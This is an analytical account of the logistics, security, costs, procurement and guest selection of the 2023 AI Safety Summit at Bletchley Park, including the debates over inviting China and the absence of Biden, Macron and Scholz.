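Identity wrote that it put up four "large-scale temporary structures" and converted existing buildings to suit "VVIPs", the events trade's term for guests such as heads of government. In an account that FCDO Services published in January 2024, a member of its staff who volunteered at the summit wrote that there were over ten temporary structures at Bletchley Park.

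Both numbers are probably right. Identity counted only the large structures, and a site like this also needs small ones, for instance to search visitors, store equipment or shelter police officers. Other contractors may have supplied some of these. Neither account lists the structures individually, so this is only the most likely explanation.

The museum was open for most of Identity's six weeks. Contractors could fence off parts of the grounds and work there, but had the whole site to themselves for only four days, from 28 to 31 October. FCDO Services reported that workers were still fitting out the interior of the venue when the volunteers came for a walkthrough before the summit. Some late work was to be expected, because furniture, screens and cables go into a temporary building last, and no account mentions a room that was unfinished on 1 November. But the schedule left the organisers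 little time to fix any problems with the rooms.

The organisers also used two sites elsewhere in Milton Keynes. They turned the city's football stadium into an accreditation and security centre, where staff could check identities and issue passes. This kept queues and people without valid papers away from the summit. The emergency services had a hub at the Milton Keynes Bowl, an open-air concert venue. Both places are built for crowds and vehicles, whereas historic buildings take up much of the space at Bletchley Park, and the temporary structures had to fit around them.

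### The museum's nine days

The museum was closed from 28 October to 5 November, covering the four days before the summit, the two days of the summit and the three days after it. The last three days gave contractors time to clear enough of the site for visitors to return.

The Bletchley Park Trust did not publish the hire fee that made up for its lost income, but its accounts allow a rough guess. It earned £574,812 from property rentals and charges in 2023, up from £109,488 the year before. The summit may explain much of that increase of about £465,000, although the Trust also opened a new auditorium in September that it could hire out to other customers. Visitors paid roughly £3.7 million for admission in 2023, including donations made in place of a ticket price, which averages a little over £90,000 for nine days. If even half of the extra rental income came from the summit, the Trust earned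 considerably more from the organisers than it lost in admissions.

The organisers also paid for repairs and what the Trust called "refreshment works". During 2023 workers cleaned and repaired the stonework on the front of the mansion, redecorated some of the interior and resurfaced some of the roads. The Trust did not say which of these jobs the organisers had funded, so some may have been ordinary maintenance.

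### The security operation

Thames Valley Police ran the security operation, with Assistant Chief Constable Robert France in command. The force was used to this kind of work, with Windsor Castle and Chequers, the prime minister's country house, both in its area. Its *Chief Constable statement of accounts 2023 24* (2025) lists the summit alongside the coronation of King Charles, Royal Ascot, the Reading Festival and visits by Biden and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A force less practised at protecting foreign leaders would probably have found ten weeks' public notice of the venue much harder to manage.

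The police introduced the restrictions in stages. The table combines dates from the local radio stations MKFM and Bucks Radio with those in the BBC's *Bletchley Park security and flight restrictions begin*.

| Date in 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 21 October | Drone restrictions began over a wide area around Bletchley Park |
| 27 October | Police banned parking and stopping on eight nearby roads, including part of Buckingham Road |
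| 28 October | The museum closed, as did a nearby path for walkers and cyclists |
| 29 October, midday | Sherwood Drive, which runs past the site, closed to through traffic near the station, and Wilton Avenue closed except for access to homes |
| 30 October | The airspace restriction widened to all aircraft except emergency flights |
| 1 November | Five roads closed fully, with exceptions for residents |
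| 3 November | The parking and road restrictions ended |
| 4 November, morning | The airspace restriction ended |
| 6 November | The museum reopened |

Drones were probably the first concern because anyone could have used one to photograph the site during construction. The parking ban kept unattended vehicles away from the perimeter, and the police warned that they might tow any they found. Pedestrians could still use the side of Sherwood Drive nearest the railway station.

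The strictest limits applied to a few residential streets for about three days. Two of them, Welchman Court and Tiltman Lane, are named after wartime codebreakers. MKFM reported that the police were contacting residents of the closed roads directly about exceptions. France acknowledged that the summit would cause some disruption, and he thanked people in Bletchley in advance for their patience.

The police put barriers across footpaths and roads, and residents were told to expect security fencing, according to MKFM's *Police to provide constant presence as world leaders head to Milton Keynes*. The BBC's *Bletchley mounted police and drones to patrol AI summit* reported that mounted officers, a drone unit and extra officers in uniform and plain clothes also patrolled Bletchley and the wider city. Sergeant Rob Mann, of the police's Joint Operations Unit, told the public that there were many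 more measures "that you will not see". The published timetable therefore covers only part of the operation, probably the part that needed the least planning.

On 10 October the FCDO hired a company called Controlled Events to provide consultancy for a "Multi Agency Testing Exercise", according to a notice on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2024). In exercises like this, the police, the other emergency services and the organisers usually work through an imagined emergency to check whether their plans would work together. The contract began on 17 October, 15 days before the summit opened. If the exercise took place after that date, the agencies had two weeks at most to fix any problems it exposed. A late date was probably unavoidable, because the building work had started only in late September and the agencies needed a plan before they could test it.

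### What it cost

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £27.7 million on the summit in the 2023–24 financial year. It disclosed the figure in September 2024 in a reply to a freedom of information request, published as *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024). The requester had asked only how much the department spent, and the department gave no breakdown.

That comes to about £185,000 for each of the roughly 150 people who attended. Dividing the total this way is a little unfair, because much of the cost of a secure site is the same for 150 guests as for 300, but it does suggest that keeping the meeting small did not make it cheap.

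The £27.7 million was "the cost to the department", so it may leave out money spent by other parts of government, most obviously the FCDO, which was Identity's client and the buyer in the £21,000 contract for the testing exercise. DSIT may have reimbursed the FCDO for both. It probably did for the construction, since it is hard to see how a department could spend £27.7 million on a two-day meeting without paying for the buildings. It is unclear whether the total includes the work of embassies or the time of volunteers from other departments. It probably excludes the AI exhibition that DSIT agreed to fund at the museum, because the Trust planned to develop it during 2024 and 2025, largely after the financial year had ended.

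Policing is the other likely gap. The Home Office can give a police force a special grant towards exceptional costs, but the UK government's *Special grant applications* (2025) has no entry for the AI summit or for Thames Valley Police in 2023–24. The force may still have received other government funding. The same list has no grant to Devon and Cornwall Police for the 2021 G7 summit in Cornwall, which needed an enormous police operation, so the government has other ways to pay for policing summits. DSIT or the FCDO could have paid Thames Valley Police directly.

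According to the list, the Home Office paid London's Metropolitan Police £4.6 million for the 2018 Commonwealth summit, £2.8 million for a NATO meeting in December 2019 and £1.2 million for the Africa Investment Summit in January 2020. It gave Thames Valley Police £5.5 million for an American president's visit in 2018. If policing the AI summit cost between the lowest and highest of these amounts, it would add between 4 and 20 per cent to DSIT's figure, assuming that figure did not already include any of it.

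Even a grant might not have covered the full expense. In February 2026 Matthew Barber, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, complained that for state visits at Windsor the Home Office met additional costs such as equipment hire but did not pay for officers' time (Thames Valley Police and Crime Commissioner, *Thames Valley Police short-changed by government over state visits*). He was not discussing the AI summit, but if the Home Office treated it in the same way, local policing absorbed a cost that appears in none of the published totals.

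### Contracts without competition

The government awarded at least two contracts connected with the summit without inviting other firms to bid. The smaller was for the testing exercise, which the FCDO recorded as a single-source purchase. The larger paid Faculty, a London AI company, £487,325 for "AI Safety Research Services". The notice on Contracts Finder (2023) links to the government's introduction to the summit, and the contract ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit closed. The buyer was almost certainly DSIT, which used nearly identical wording for another research contract that month.

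That other contract, worth £406,100, went to the security company Trail of Bits. It was for tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). The work was for the government's AI taskforce, and the notice does not mention the summit, though the tests may still have helped with the taskforce's demonstrations there.

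The three contracts, for research and emergency planning, total about £914,000. That equals 3 per cent of what DSIT spent on the summit, though DSIT may not have counted any of them in its total. How the government bought the construction work matters much more, but there is little evidence about it. Identity described itself as the FCDO's preferred agency, which suggests that the ministry used an existing arrangement. Such arrangements often follow an earlier competition, so the lack of a new one for Bletchley would not be a sign that anybody broke the rules.

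### Whether haste raised the bill

No published source links the cost of the summit to the short timetable. DSIT did not explain its total. Identity emphasised how quickly it had worked but did not publish a price. The government justified awarding the two research contracts without competition by saying that only Faculty and Trail of Bits could do the work. It cited a "unique capability" at Faculty and technical reasons for Trail of Bits.

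These justifications are weak evidence that haste played no part. Procurement law at the time let departments skip a competition in cases of extreme urgency, but only if the urgency was unforeseeable and not of their own making. The government had picked the summit's date itself, so DSIT could hardly have relied on that exception even if time was the real problem. A full competition usually takes at least a month and often several. Faculty's whole contract lasted eight and a half weeks, so a competition would have left little time for the research.

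The hurry probably raised construction costs, because a customer with six weeks to go can't easily shop around, and contractors charge more for overtime and for equipment at short notice. But the venue was also expensive. Even with a year's notice, Bletchley Park would have needed temporary buildings, fencing and off-site accreditation, and the organisers would still have had to build around a museum that was open to visitors. The two effects can't be separated without a breakdown of the £27.7 million. Choosing a museum over an existing conference venue probably added more to the bill than the lack of time did, although that is a guess.

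A similar event with a longer lead time would help to settle the matter. The best candidate is the European Political Community meeting of 18 July 2024, where leaders from across Europe met to discuss subjects such as Ukraine and illegal migration. Britain was again the host, and the venue, Blenheim Palace in Oxfordshire, was another historic house in Thames Valley Police's area. The government expected around 50 leaders, according to its *UK to host European Political Community meeting in July 2024*, far more than came to Bletchley, but the meeting lasted only one day. No official figure for its cost appears to be available.

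There is also no total cost figure for the 2025 summit between Britain and the European Union. When a member of the House of Lords asked for one in April 2026, the minister replied that it had not been possible to answer before the parliamentary session ended and promised to write to the member, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Relations with EU* (2026). DSIT was fairly open by comparison, though only after a formal request. The police grants are the only official figures that allow any comparison between summits, and they cover a small part of the cost.

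### How the site worked on the day

The programme on the first day started at 10:30, but Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who attended as a researcher from Stanford University, said that everybody had to go through security between 7 and 8 in the morning. Delegates staying in London would have had to leave before dawn. Nobody could fly in by helicopter, because the airspace restriction covered all aircraft except emergency flights.

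The police probably wanted most delegates inside before ministers began to arrive with their own protection teams, because it is easier to search 150 people early than while official cars are coming through the same gates. As a result, those delegates had to wait at least two and a half hours.

In a video for the news outlet GZERO, Schaake described a long reception over coffee where old colleagues met and people from business, government, universities and civil society started to mingle. She thought this might have contributed to the summit's success. The organisers may have intended this, but the hour set aside for security suggests that the reception was mainly a by-product of getting everyone through the checks.

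Once the sessions began, each delegation depended on staff to guide it. The volunteer from FCDO Services, usually a head of sustainability, looked after Australia's deputy prime minister and its industry and science minister. She had to get both to the right place at the right time and arrange private meetings with other delegations. She recalled that the volunteers had "some guidance" but learned a lot as they went along, and saved time by sharing what they found out.

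This was partly improvised, but volunteers at a large event nearly always learn some of the job on the day, and she remembered the experience as intensive but enjoyable. With a longer lead time the organisers could have trained the volunteers better, although they would still have been working on a site finished only a few days earlier.

Journalists saw much less of the meeting because the organisers confined them to a media centre, away from the rooms where delegates were talking. Teams from the BBC, ITV, Sky, CNN and Al Jazeera were on site throughout, according to the Bletchley Park Trust. However, they could not walk up to a minister between sessions. This made it easier for delegates to talk privately, but it left reporters more dependent on official statements and arranged interviews than they would have been in a hotel or conference centre, where they can wait in the lobby.

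Identity counted more than 15,200 users from over 100 countries on the website that live-streamed the public parts of the summit. That was about a hundred times the number of attendees, but a modest audience for a summit with so much press coverage.

Storm Ciarán reached southern England overnight between the two days of the summit. The worst winds hit the Channel Islands and the south coast, well away from Milton Keynes, but the timing was still awkward because guests had to move between huts, a mansion and temporary buildings. FCDO Services' volunteer made sure that the Australians had umbrellas. No account mentions damage to the structures or a session delayed by the storm, and the museum reopened the following Monday as planned.

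## September and October 2023: deciding who got about a hundred places

While contractors were preparing Bletchley Park, the organisers were deciding whom to invite. On 25 September the government set a limit of around 100 people. Clifford repeated the figure on X in early October and outlined roughly how the places would be divided between ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society. He added that the limit meant "making very tough decisions about invitations", UKTN reported.

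By 7 September Britain had invited six of the European Union's 27 members, according to a report by the start-up publication Sifted cited in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees*. They were France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and were the only EU countries on the final list. Formal talks had started only that week, so the organisers must have picked the European countries almost at once, and they apparently stuck to their choice. The other 21 had to rely on the European Commission, which was invited separately.

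### Who chose the guests

No detailed account of the selection has come to light. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was a judgement about which countries, civil society groups, academics, universities and companies should take part, but he did not say who made it. DSIT probably kept the list. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told UKTN that the lack of space was a "downside of Bletchley Park" but had given the department "real focus and discipline around attendance". Clifford said "we" when he described choosing companies, so he was clearly involved. The decision on the most delicate invitation, to China, involved the foreign secretary and Downing Street.

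In October an MP asked whether Britain had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genetics company, or any firm in which BGI had invested. Scully replied on 23 October that the government had considered national security in choosing its guests, but he did not say whether BGI was one of them. BGI was not on the list that came out eight days later.

The organisers explained their choice of companies most fully for Sunak's session on the second day, which included nine developers. Clifford told the committee that they began with the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They added Mistral, a new French company, because it concentrated on open-source models and they wanted that view represented. The ninth was Elon Musk's AI company. Clifford joked about its "little-known" chief executive but gave no other explanation for including it.

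The choice of companies for the first day is harder to explain. Clifford had said in October that they would be the ones building the most powerful models, but the guests included the British chip designer Graphcore, Sony, the American data company Palantir and the German defence start-up Helsing. None was known in 2023 for building frontier AI. Perhaps the organisers wanted advice from firms that supply or use the models, or perhaps they made exceptions once it was clear that more than 100 people would attend.

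### Waiting for the list

The government did not publish its guest list until the day before the summit. On 23 October, nine days before the opening, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023) printed DSIT's answer to several requests for the names. The department said that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance" and called this "entirely normal" for such a summit. A day later, UKTN's *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* noted that there was still no official list.

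DSIT had a point, since hosts usually wait until their guests have confirmed, and a public withdrawal embarrasses both sides, though a president's withdrawal matters much more than a university's. Some companies were already talking to the press. Graphcore told UKTN that it had an invitation, and Faculty's chief executive said he was going. The government could probably have named the confirmed companies, universities and charities in mid-October without upsetting anybody on the list. Doing so would also have given excluded groups two more weeks to object, which may have been a reason to wait.

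The list of 31 October has 120 entries, not counting Britain.

| Category | Entries | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 33% |
| Foreign governments | 27 | 23% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% |

If Clifford's four groups had received equal shares, companies would have had a quarter of the places, and academics and civil society half between them. Companies got somewhat more than that, and academics and civil society got less. The comparison is rough because the entries are organisations, and some sent more than one person. Australia, for example, sent two ministers.

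The largest category, with 46 entries, is also less varied than it looks. The UK government listed the University of Oxford three times, under its own name, as the Oxford Internet Institute and as the Blavatnik School of Government. It listed Stanford University twice. In total, 17 entries are universities or parts of them, from 14 institutions. Most of the others are think tanks, research institutes, campaign groups, national academies and funders. This may be why Margetts described herself as "one of the very few academics" there. Cambridge is not on the list, though one of its researchers could have attended for another body.

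Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among them, 18 of them large, established firms and 16 start-ups or growing young companies. By a rough count, about three-quarters of the academic and civil society bodies were American or British. Only six were from Africa, Asia or Latin America, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National University of Cordoba in Argentina.

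The governments came from more parts of the world. Eight were European, nine were from Asia and the Pacific, four were from the Middle East, counting Turkey, and three were from Africa. Brazil was the only Latin American country until Chile joined. A writer for the LSE blog still thought this did not match Sunak's talk of a "truly global" panel of experts, because Britain had invited only a few countries. Clifford told the committee that delegates at the summit had also often raised the place of the global south in AI.

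The organisers already knew several of the guests. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which was on the list, and Black held a fellowship at the Blavatnik School. Faculty and Trail of Bits both had research contracts with the government that autumn. All four organisations did relevant work, and there is no evidence of anything improper. But people who have to choose more than 100 organisations in a few weeks naturally start with the ones they know, which makes it harder for an unfamiliar group to get in.

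The government did not publish the names of the people these organisations sent. In November an MP asked for both the invitation list and the attendance list. In the UK government's answer of 28 November, the minister Saqib Bhatti pointed to the published list of organisations and did not mention the invitations. In the UK government's second answer, in January 2024, he wrote that a more detailed list of attendees would follow "in due course" and that officials were following data protection rules. Data protection is a better reason for withholding the names of junior researchers than those of ministers and chief executives, many of whom had appeared on television at the summit, for whom it is a weak one.

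### The invitation to China

China was the most disputed guest. The government was still arguing over whether to invite it, a dispute Bloomberg had reported in August, when relations between the two countries got worse. In September the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act on suspicion of spying for China. He insisted that he was innocent. HuffPost UK reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had told the Daily Mail that Britain should keep China out because it was not part of the "free world", and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak".

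Cleverly confirmed the invitation to China on 19 September (Guernsey Press, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, 2023). He argued that Britain could not protect its public if it chose to "exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). He had visited Beijing at the end of August, the first British foreign secretary to do so in five years. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, also defended the invitation.

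The defence of inviting China rested on what the country could do with AI and didn't depend on trusting its government. Clifford made much the same case in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, published in The House, writing that AI does not stop at borders and that the talks had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences". Some Labour politicians agreed. Darren Jones, a member of the shadow cabinet, wrote for UKTN that China "ought to be" there.

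It is less clear whether Britain invited President Xi Jinping, who did not attend. Downing Street would not say, and told reporters that China would decide whom to send, according to The Independent. Just before the summit, a source told Reuters that Britain had "initially" invited Xi. The source also said a big discussion about whether to invite any Chinese officials had concluded that leaving China out would be "counter-productive". According to another report, Britain upgraded the invitation to one for Xi, which would mean it had first invited someone less senior. The two accounts could both be true of different stages, but there is no way to tell without the letter.

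China did not accept its invitation until late October. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, announced the acceptance on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. He said ministers expected Chinese officials to attend but would wait and see whether they turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

The news brought more objections. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She also wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her reminder to Sunak that Dowden himself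 had in 2020 ordered the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks.

Truss's objection would have been stronger if the summit had been about to produce binding commitments or share secrets with the Chinese delegation. The Bletchley Declaration created no obligations for China to break, and the organisers kept the security testing for a session that China did not attend. The Huawei comparison is weak too, because Huawei's equipment would have been inside British networks, whereas the delegates were only attending a meeting. She was probably right that China would treat the declaration as little constraint, but every other signatory could do the same.

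China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He said at the opening on 1 November that Beijing was ready to work more closely with others on an international framework for governing AI, according to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety*. The guest list also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

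There was then some confusion over whether China took part on the second day. Wu did not appear in the official photograph or the public handshakes, and Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants. British officials would not say why. On 3 November China's science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that Britain had not acknowledged Wu's attendance.

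Both governments were probably telling the truth, but about different meetings. Wu attended Donelan's meeting, which fits the Chinese statement, but not Sunak's, which fits the British list. Clifford later told MPs that this was always the plan. He had an interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with what Dowden told Bloomberg TV on the first day, that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. The British government could have prevented the confusion by explaining the two meetings at the time. It may have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to China's exclusion from one of them.

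### Complaints from people left out

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The signatories wrote that the organisers had pushed aside the workers and communities whose lives AI was changing most. They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote dangers (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

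They gave examples of harm that people were already suffering. They wrote that employers were using algorithms to fire people, lenders were judging applicants by their postcode, and a few large companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that "it shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI.

The signatories wrote before the government published its list, which included two of them, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The list still supports their claim that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited", because it includes no trade union and omits Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International.

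Mian told MPs that the press had "slightly overdone" the complaints. He said that the supposed split between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about extinction was "massively oversold", and that the list did not favour either. He was largely right. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, attended, as did the Centre for AI Safety, best known for its warnings about extinction. The Ada Lovelace Institute also had a place, although its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, had told Tech Monitor that he was concerned about the summit's narrow focus on frontier AI. But Mian's answer did not address the unions' complaint about who would speak for workers.

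Clifford's best evidence that the summit took these harms seriously was a demonstration at one roundtable. Researchers showed that an AI model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. This was very close to what the unions wanted to discuss.

*Sunak's AI Safety Summit*, published by Progress, argued that the 40 corporations were far larger and richer than the few groups that spoke for citizens. Some of the 40 were actually trade bodies or small research groups such as Apollo Research, but the companies certainly had far more resources. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government was more sympathetic. He reported the criticism of a "narrow cast list" in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

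Labour, then the main opposition party, complained that the government had told it nothing. "We're being left in the dark", said Alex Davies-Jones, its shadow technology minister, in PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*. She was getting her news from technology companies, academics and foreign contacts. Peter Kyle, who was responsible for science and technology in the shadow cabinet, confirmed that nobody on Labour's front bench or its staff had been invited. He was speaking at an independent event instead, and said that many of the summit's guests had arranged to meet him.

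The organisers could have briefed Labour without giving it a seat, so their usual reply, that they needed a small meeting, doesn't answer this criticism. International summits do not normally include the host's opposition. But an election was likely in 2024, and a Labour government might have had to keep the promises Britain made at Bletchley, so it was in the government's interest to keep Labour informed. The organisers could have spared an hour for Kyle, even in a busy October.

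Davies-Jones also said her contacts expected patchy attendance and a "damp squib", and that one had described Sunak as "begging people to come to his party". Twenty-eight countries took part, so her contacts were too pessimistic about how many governments would come.

Start-ups also complained. Almasque, of the investment firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that governments could not support young companies properly without "the presence and perspective of the startups themselves". Clifford replied on X that he was not trying to "pull up the drawbridge", and that the aim was to scrutinise companies whose systems might be dangerous.

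He made this argument more fully to MPs, telling them that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny." He said small businesses buy access to large developers' frontier models because training their own would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so they benefit if governments make those developers test the models properly.

This argument is convincing for the testing agreement, which applied to only nine companies, but weaker for the first day, when companies also discussed what governments should do about AI. People at the government's consultation events worried that complicated rules would favour the technology giants over small firms, and more start-ups at the summit could have raised this with ministers directly. The 16 start-ups that attended, by UKTN's count, tended to be older and larger than most.

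### The events outside Bletchley

The organisers also answered that people could contribute without attending. Besides the four official events with outside bodies, the UK government reported 24 events in all, most of them with a minister present. They included meetings with venture capital firms and think tanks, and hundreds of people took part. Clifford answered questions from the public on X on 2 October, and Donelan did the same on LinkedIn two weeks later. She had also met a group of civil society organisations in September.

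Independent groups held their own meetings. Shadow ministers spoke at a series called the AI Fringe, and the organisers of the open letter all appeared at an AI and Society Forum in London on the eve of the summit. Margetts wrote of an official fringe, a "fringe of the fringe" and a post-fringe. These events let far more people discuss AI than could fit into Bletchley Park, though most of them could not talk to ministers from other countries. At least one official event was also closed to the public. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* page describes its event as a private roundtable.

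The government had promised in its introduction to the summit that the results of the four official events would "feed directly into the Summit planning". The dates make this difficult to believe. The Alan Turing Institute held its event on 11 October and the British Academy held its own on 12 October, less than a week before the organisers published the programme on 16 October. TechUK's event on 17 October and the Royal Society's on 25 October, a week before the summit, came too late to influence the choice of topics.

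The government published its summary of all the events on 31 October, alongside the guest list, which left delegates one evening to read it. The summary covers deepfakes, job losses, bias and the cost of regulation, but does not record who held each view or how many people shared it. Officials who attended the events may have passed on useful points to the roundtable chairs in private, but the consultation started at least a month too late to be an effective way for outsiders to influence the summit.

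### What more time would have changed

More time to prepare would have helped the consultation most, because the organisers could have heard from the public before they wrote the programme. They could also have looked beyond organisations they already knew, and given small charities and foreign universities longer to arrange travel. China might have replied earlier. Britain publicly confirmed China's invitation 43 days before the summit opened, though it may have approached China privately before that.

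The government would probably have left out the trade unions even with a year's notice. It had decided early on that other international bodies should deal with job losses, so it had little reason to invite the people who knew most about them. The meeting grew from 100 people to about 150 and easily had room for a few union officials. Amnesty and the other human rights groups were in much the same position as the unions, although the roundtable on social harms gave them a stronger claim to an invitation.

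The size of the meeting mattered more for most start-ups and most EU governments. The organisers could not have admitted many of the thousands of start-ups or the 21 uninvited EU members without giving up the small discussion they wanted. They had chosen the six European countries by early September, so they were not cutting names at the last minute.

Some absences are impossible to explain without the list of invitations. South Africa, for example, was not among the 27 foreign governments that attended, though UKTN had expected it to be. Britain may never have invited it, or South Africa may have declined because it had too little notice to send a minister.

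## October and November 2023: which heads of government came, and why Biden, Macron and Scholz did not

Each government that Britain invited decided whom to send. Sunak wanted other heads of government at his own session on 2 November. Of the six other G7 leaders, only Giorgia Meloni of Italy came to Bletchley Park. Fumio Kishida of Japan joined online. Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron, Olaf Scholz and Canada's Justin Trudeau sent representatives.

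None of those four seems to have explained his absence in public. Most of the clues come from anonymous briefings, official diaries and, for Scholz, what his government later told the German parliament.

### Seven weeks of guessing

On 15 September, 47 days before the summit opened, Akin Gump's lawyers wrote that four senior figures had "reportedly confirmed" their attendance: Macron, Trudeau, the American vice-president Kamala Harris, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Harris and von der Leyen came, but Macron and Trudeau did not. The lawyers were relaying other people's reports, and people can easily repeat a friendly reply from a leader's office as a confirmation.

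Doubts about whether Scholz would attend became public in mid-October. The Week's *The AI Safety Summit* cites a BBC report that he was likely to stay away and that this could start a "domino effect" among other leaders such as Macron. On 17 October Sunak's spokesman answered that the summit would bring together "the right group of individuals". He refused to speculate about Scholz and said other countries would announce their own attendance, according to LBC's *No 10 insists it is ‘confident’ in AI summit* (2023).

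Four days later, Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) gave the fullest count of which leaders would attend. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Scholz and Trudeau, like Biden, would skip the summit. Macron and Kishida had not decided, and Meloni was the only G7 leader apart from Sunak who had signed up. The sources also said that every invited country was sending somebody senior. The British government told Bloomberg that "international representation will vary by country".

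None of the three leaders Bloomberg had counted as absent changed his mind, and neither of the two it had counted as undecided travelled to Britain. But there is little sign that one leader's refusal led the others to decline. People had expected Harris instead of Biden for at least a month before the BBC's report, and Macron had another trip to prepare. If one leader's decision did make it easier for the rest, it was probably Biden's.

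Harris's office confirmed her visit on 26 October, six days before the opening. Gill noted that day that von der Leyen was still unconfirmed, although she attended a week later. British officials almost certainly knew about Harris sooner, since they were in daily contact with Washington by then and Bloomberg had already named her. They probably did not yet know whether von der Leyen would come.

On 30 October, two days before the summit, reporters asked whether Sunak felt that other leaders were snubbing him. "No, not at all," his spokesman replied, according to LBC's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (2023), but he could not give them an updated guest list.

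The list published the next day named governments, not people, so it was unclear which leaders would attend. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023), published just after midnight on the opening day, began by reporting that Biden and Macron were not coming. Further down, it described Macron, Scholz and Trudeau only as "unlikely to show up", although Macron's travel plans had been public for nearly a week.

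### Biden

The White House announced in *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen* (2023) that Harris would represent the United States at Bletchley Park on 2 November, but it gave no reason for Biden's absence. It said the trip built on her "leadership on AI policy". Bloomberg's sources gave no reason either. A senior British minister told Bloomberg that the Americans had been supportive and were prepared to let Britain take on the tricky job of bringing countries together.

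Biden was in the United States on both days of the summit. On 1 November he spoke at a farm in Minnesota, and on 2 November he received Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, at the White House. On 3 November he hosted an economic summit for leaders from across the Americas. To attend Sunak's session, he would almost certainly have had to miss the meeting with Boric and return home just before his own guests arrived.

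The war between Israel and Hamas is a poor explanation for Biden's absence, because it began on 7 October and Akin Gump had reported in September that Harris was coming. Late notice is more plausible but doesn't explain much. Harris's name was being mentioned about three weeks after Britain announced the date on 24 August, so the White House seems to have decided fairly quickly. Biden could also travel at short notice when he thought a trip important enough, as when he flew to Israel in October.

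Biden's staff most likely treated the summit as Vice-President Kamala Harris's responsibility from the start. She already handled much of the administration's work on AI, and Biden had visited Belfast in April and London in July. In June the United States had promised only to attend "at a high level", and sending Harris kept that promise. Biden was still paying attention to AI, and on 30 October he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the American government.

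Harris was at Bletchley Park for only one of the two days. On 1 November, while ministers were meeting there, she was in London giving what Allen called a "major policy speech" on AI. Allen invited reporters to register for it, so news organisations had to cover two events at once. Allen listed civil rights, labour rights, consumer rights and privacy among the causes Harris would promote on the trip, whereas Sunak's summit was mainly about the dangers of frontier AI. On the eve of the summit, The National (2023) reported that Harris would lobby for her own approach.

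This was awkward for the hosts, but the United States was still represented on both days. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, attended on the first, and Harris attended Sunak's session on the second. When Harris visited Downing Street after the speech, Sunak told her it had been "incredibly significant", according to a White House transcript. As her host, he would probably have said that whatever he thought. But Harris could have given the speech in Washington if she had wanted to keep her distance from the summit.

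### Scholz

Scholz's was the only main absence for which a specific reason was reported. According to The Week, the BBC wrote that Berlin was thought to want to "avoid any messy overlap with G7 efforts". The G7 published its code of conduct for AI developers two days before the summit. The BBC's wording does not show who believed this about Berlin or how close that person was to the chancellor.

Two German documents help to test the claim. One is *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, the government's January 2024 answer to written questions from MPs of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. When asked how it chose its representatives, the government replied that ministries had agreed on them after considering "responsibilities and diaries". It did not mention the G7 in that part of the answer. The ministries chose Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor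 and economy minister, and Volker Wissing, the digital and transport minister.

This is weak evidence against the BBC's report. The MPs had not asked why Scholz did not attend, and a government could say "responsibilities and diaries" about almost any trip. Ministers were also unlikely to tell parliament that the chancellor avoided a British summit because it competed with the G7.

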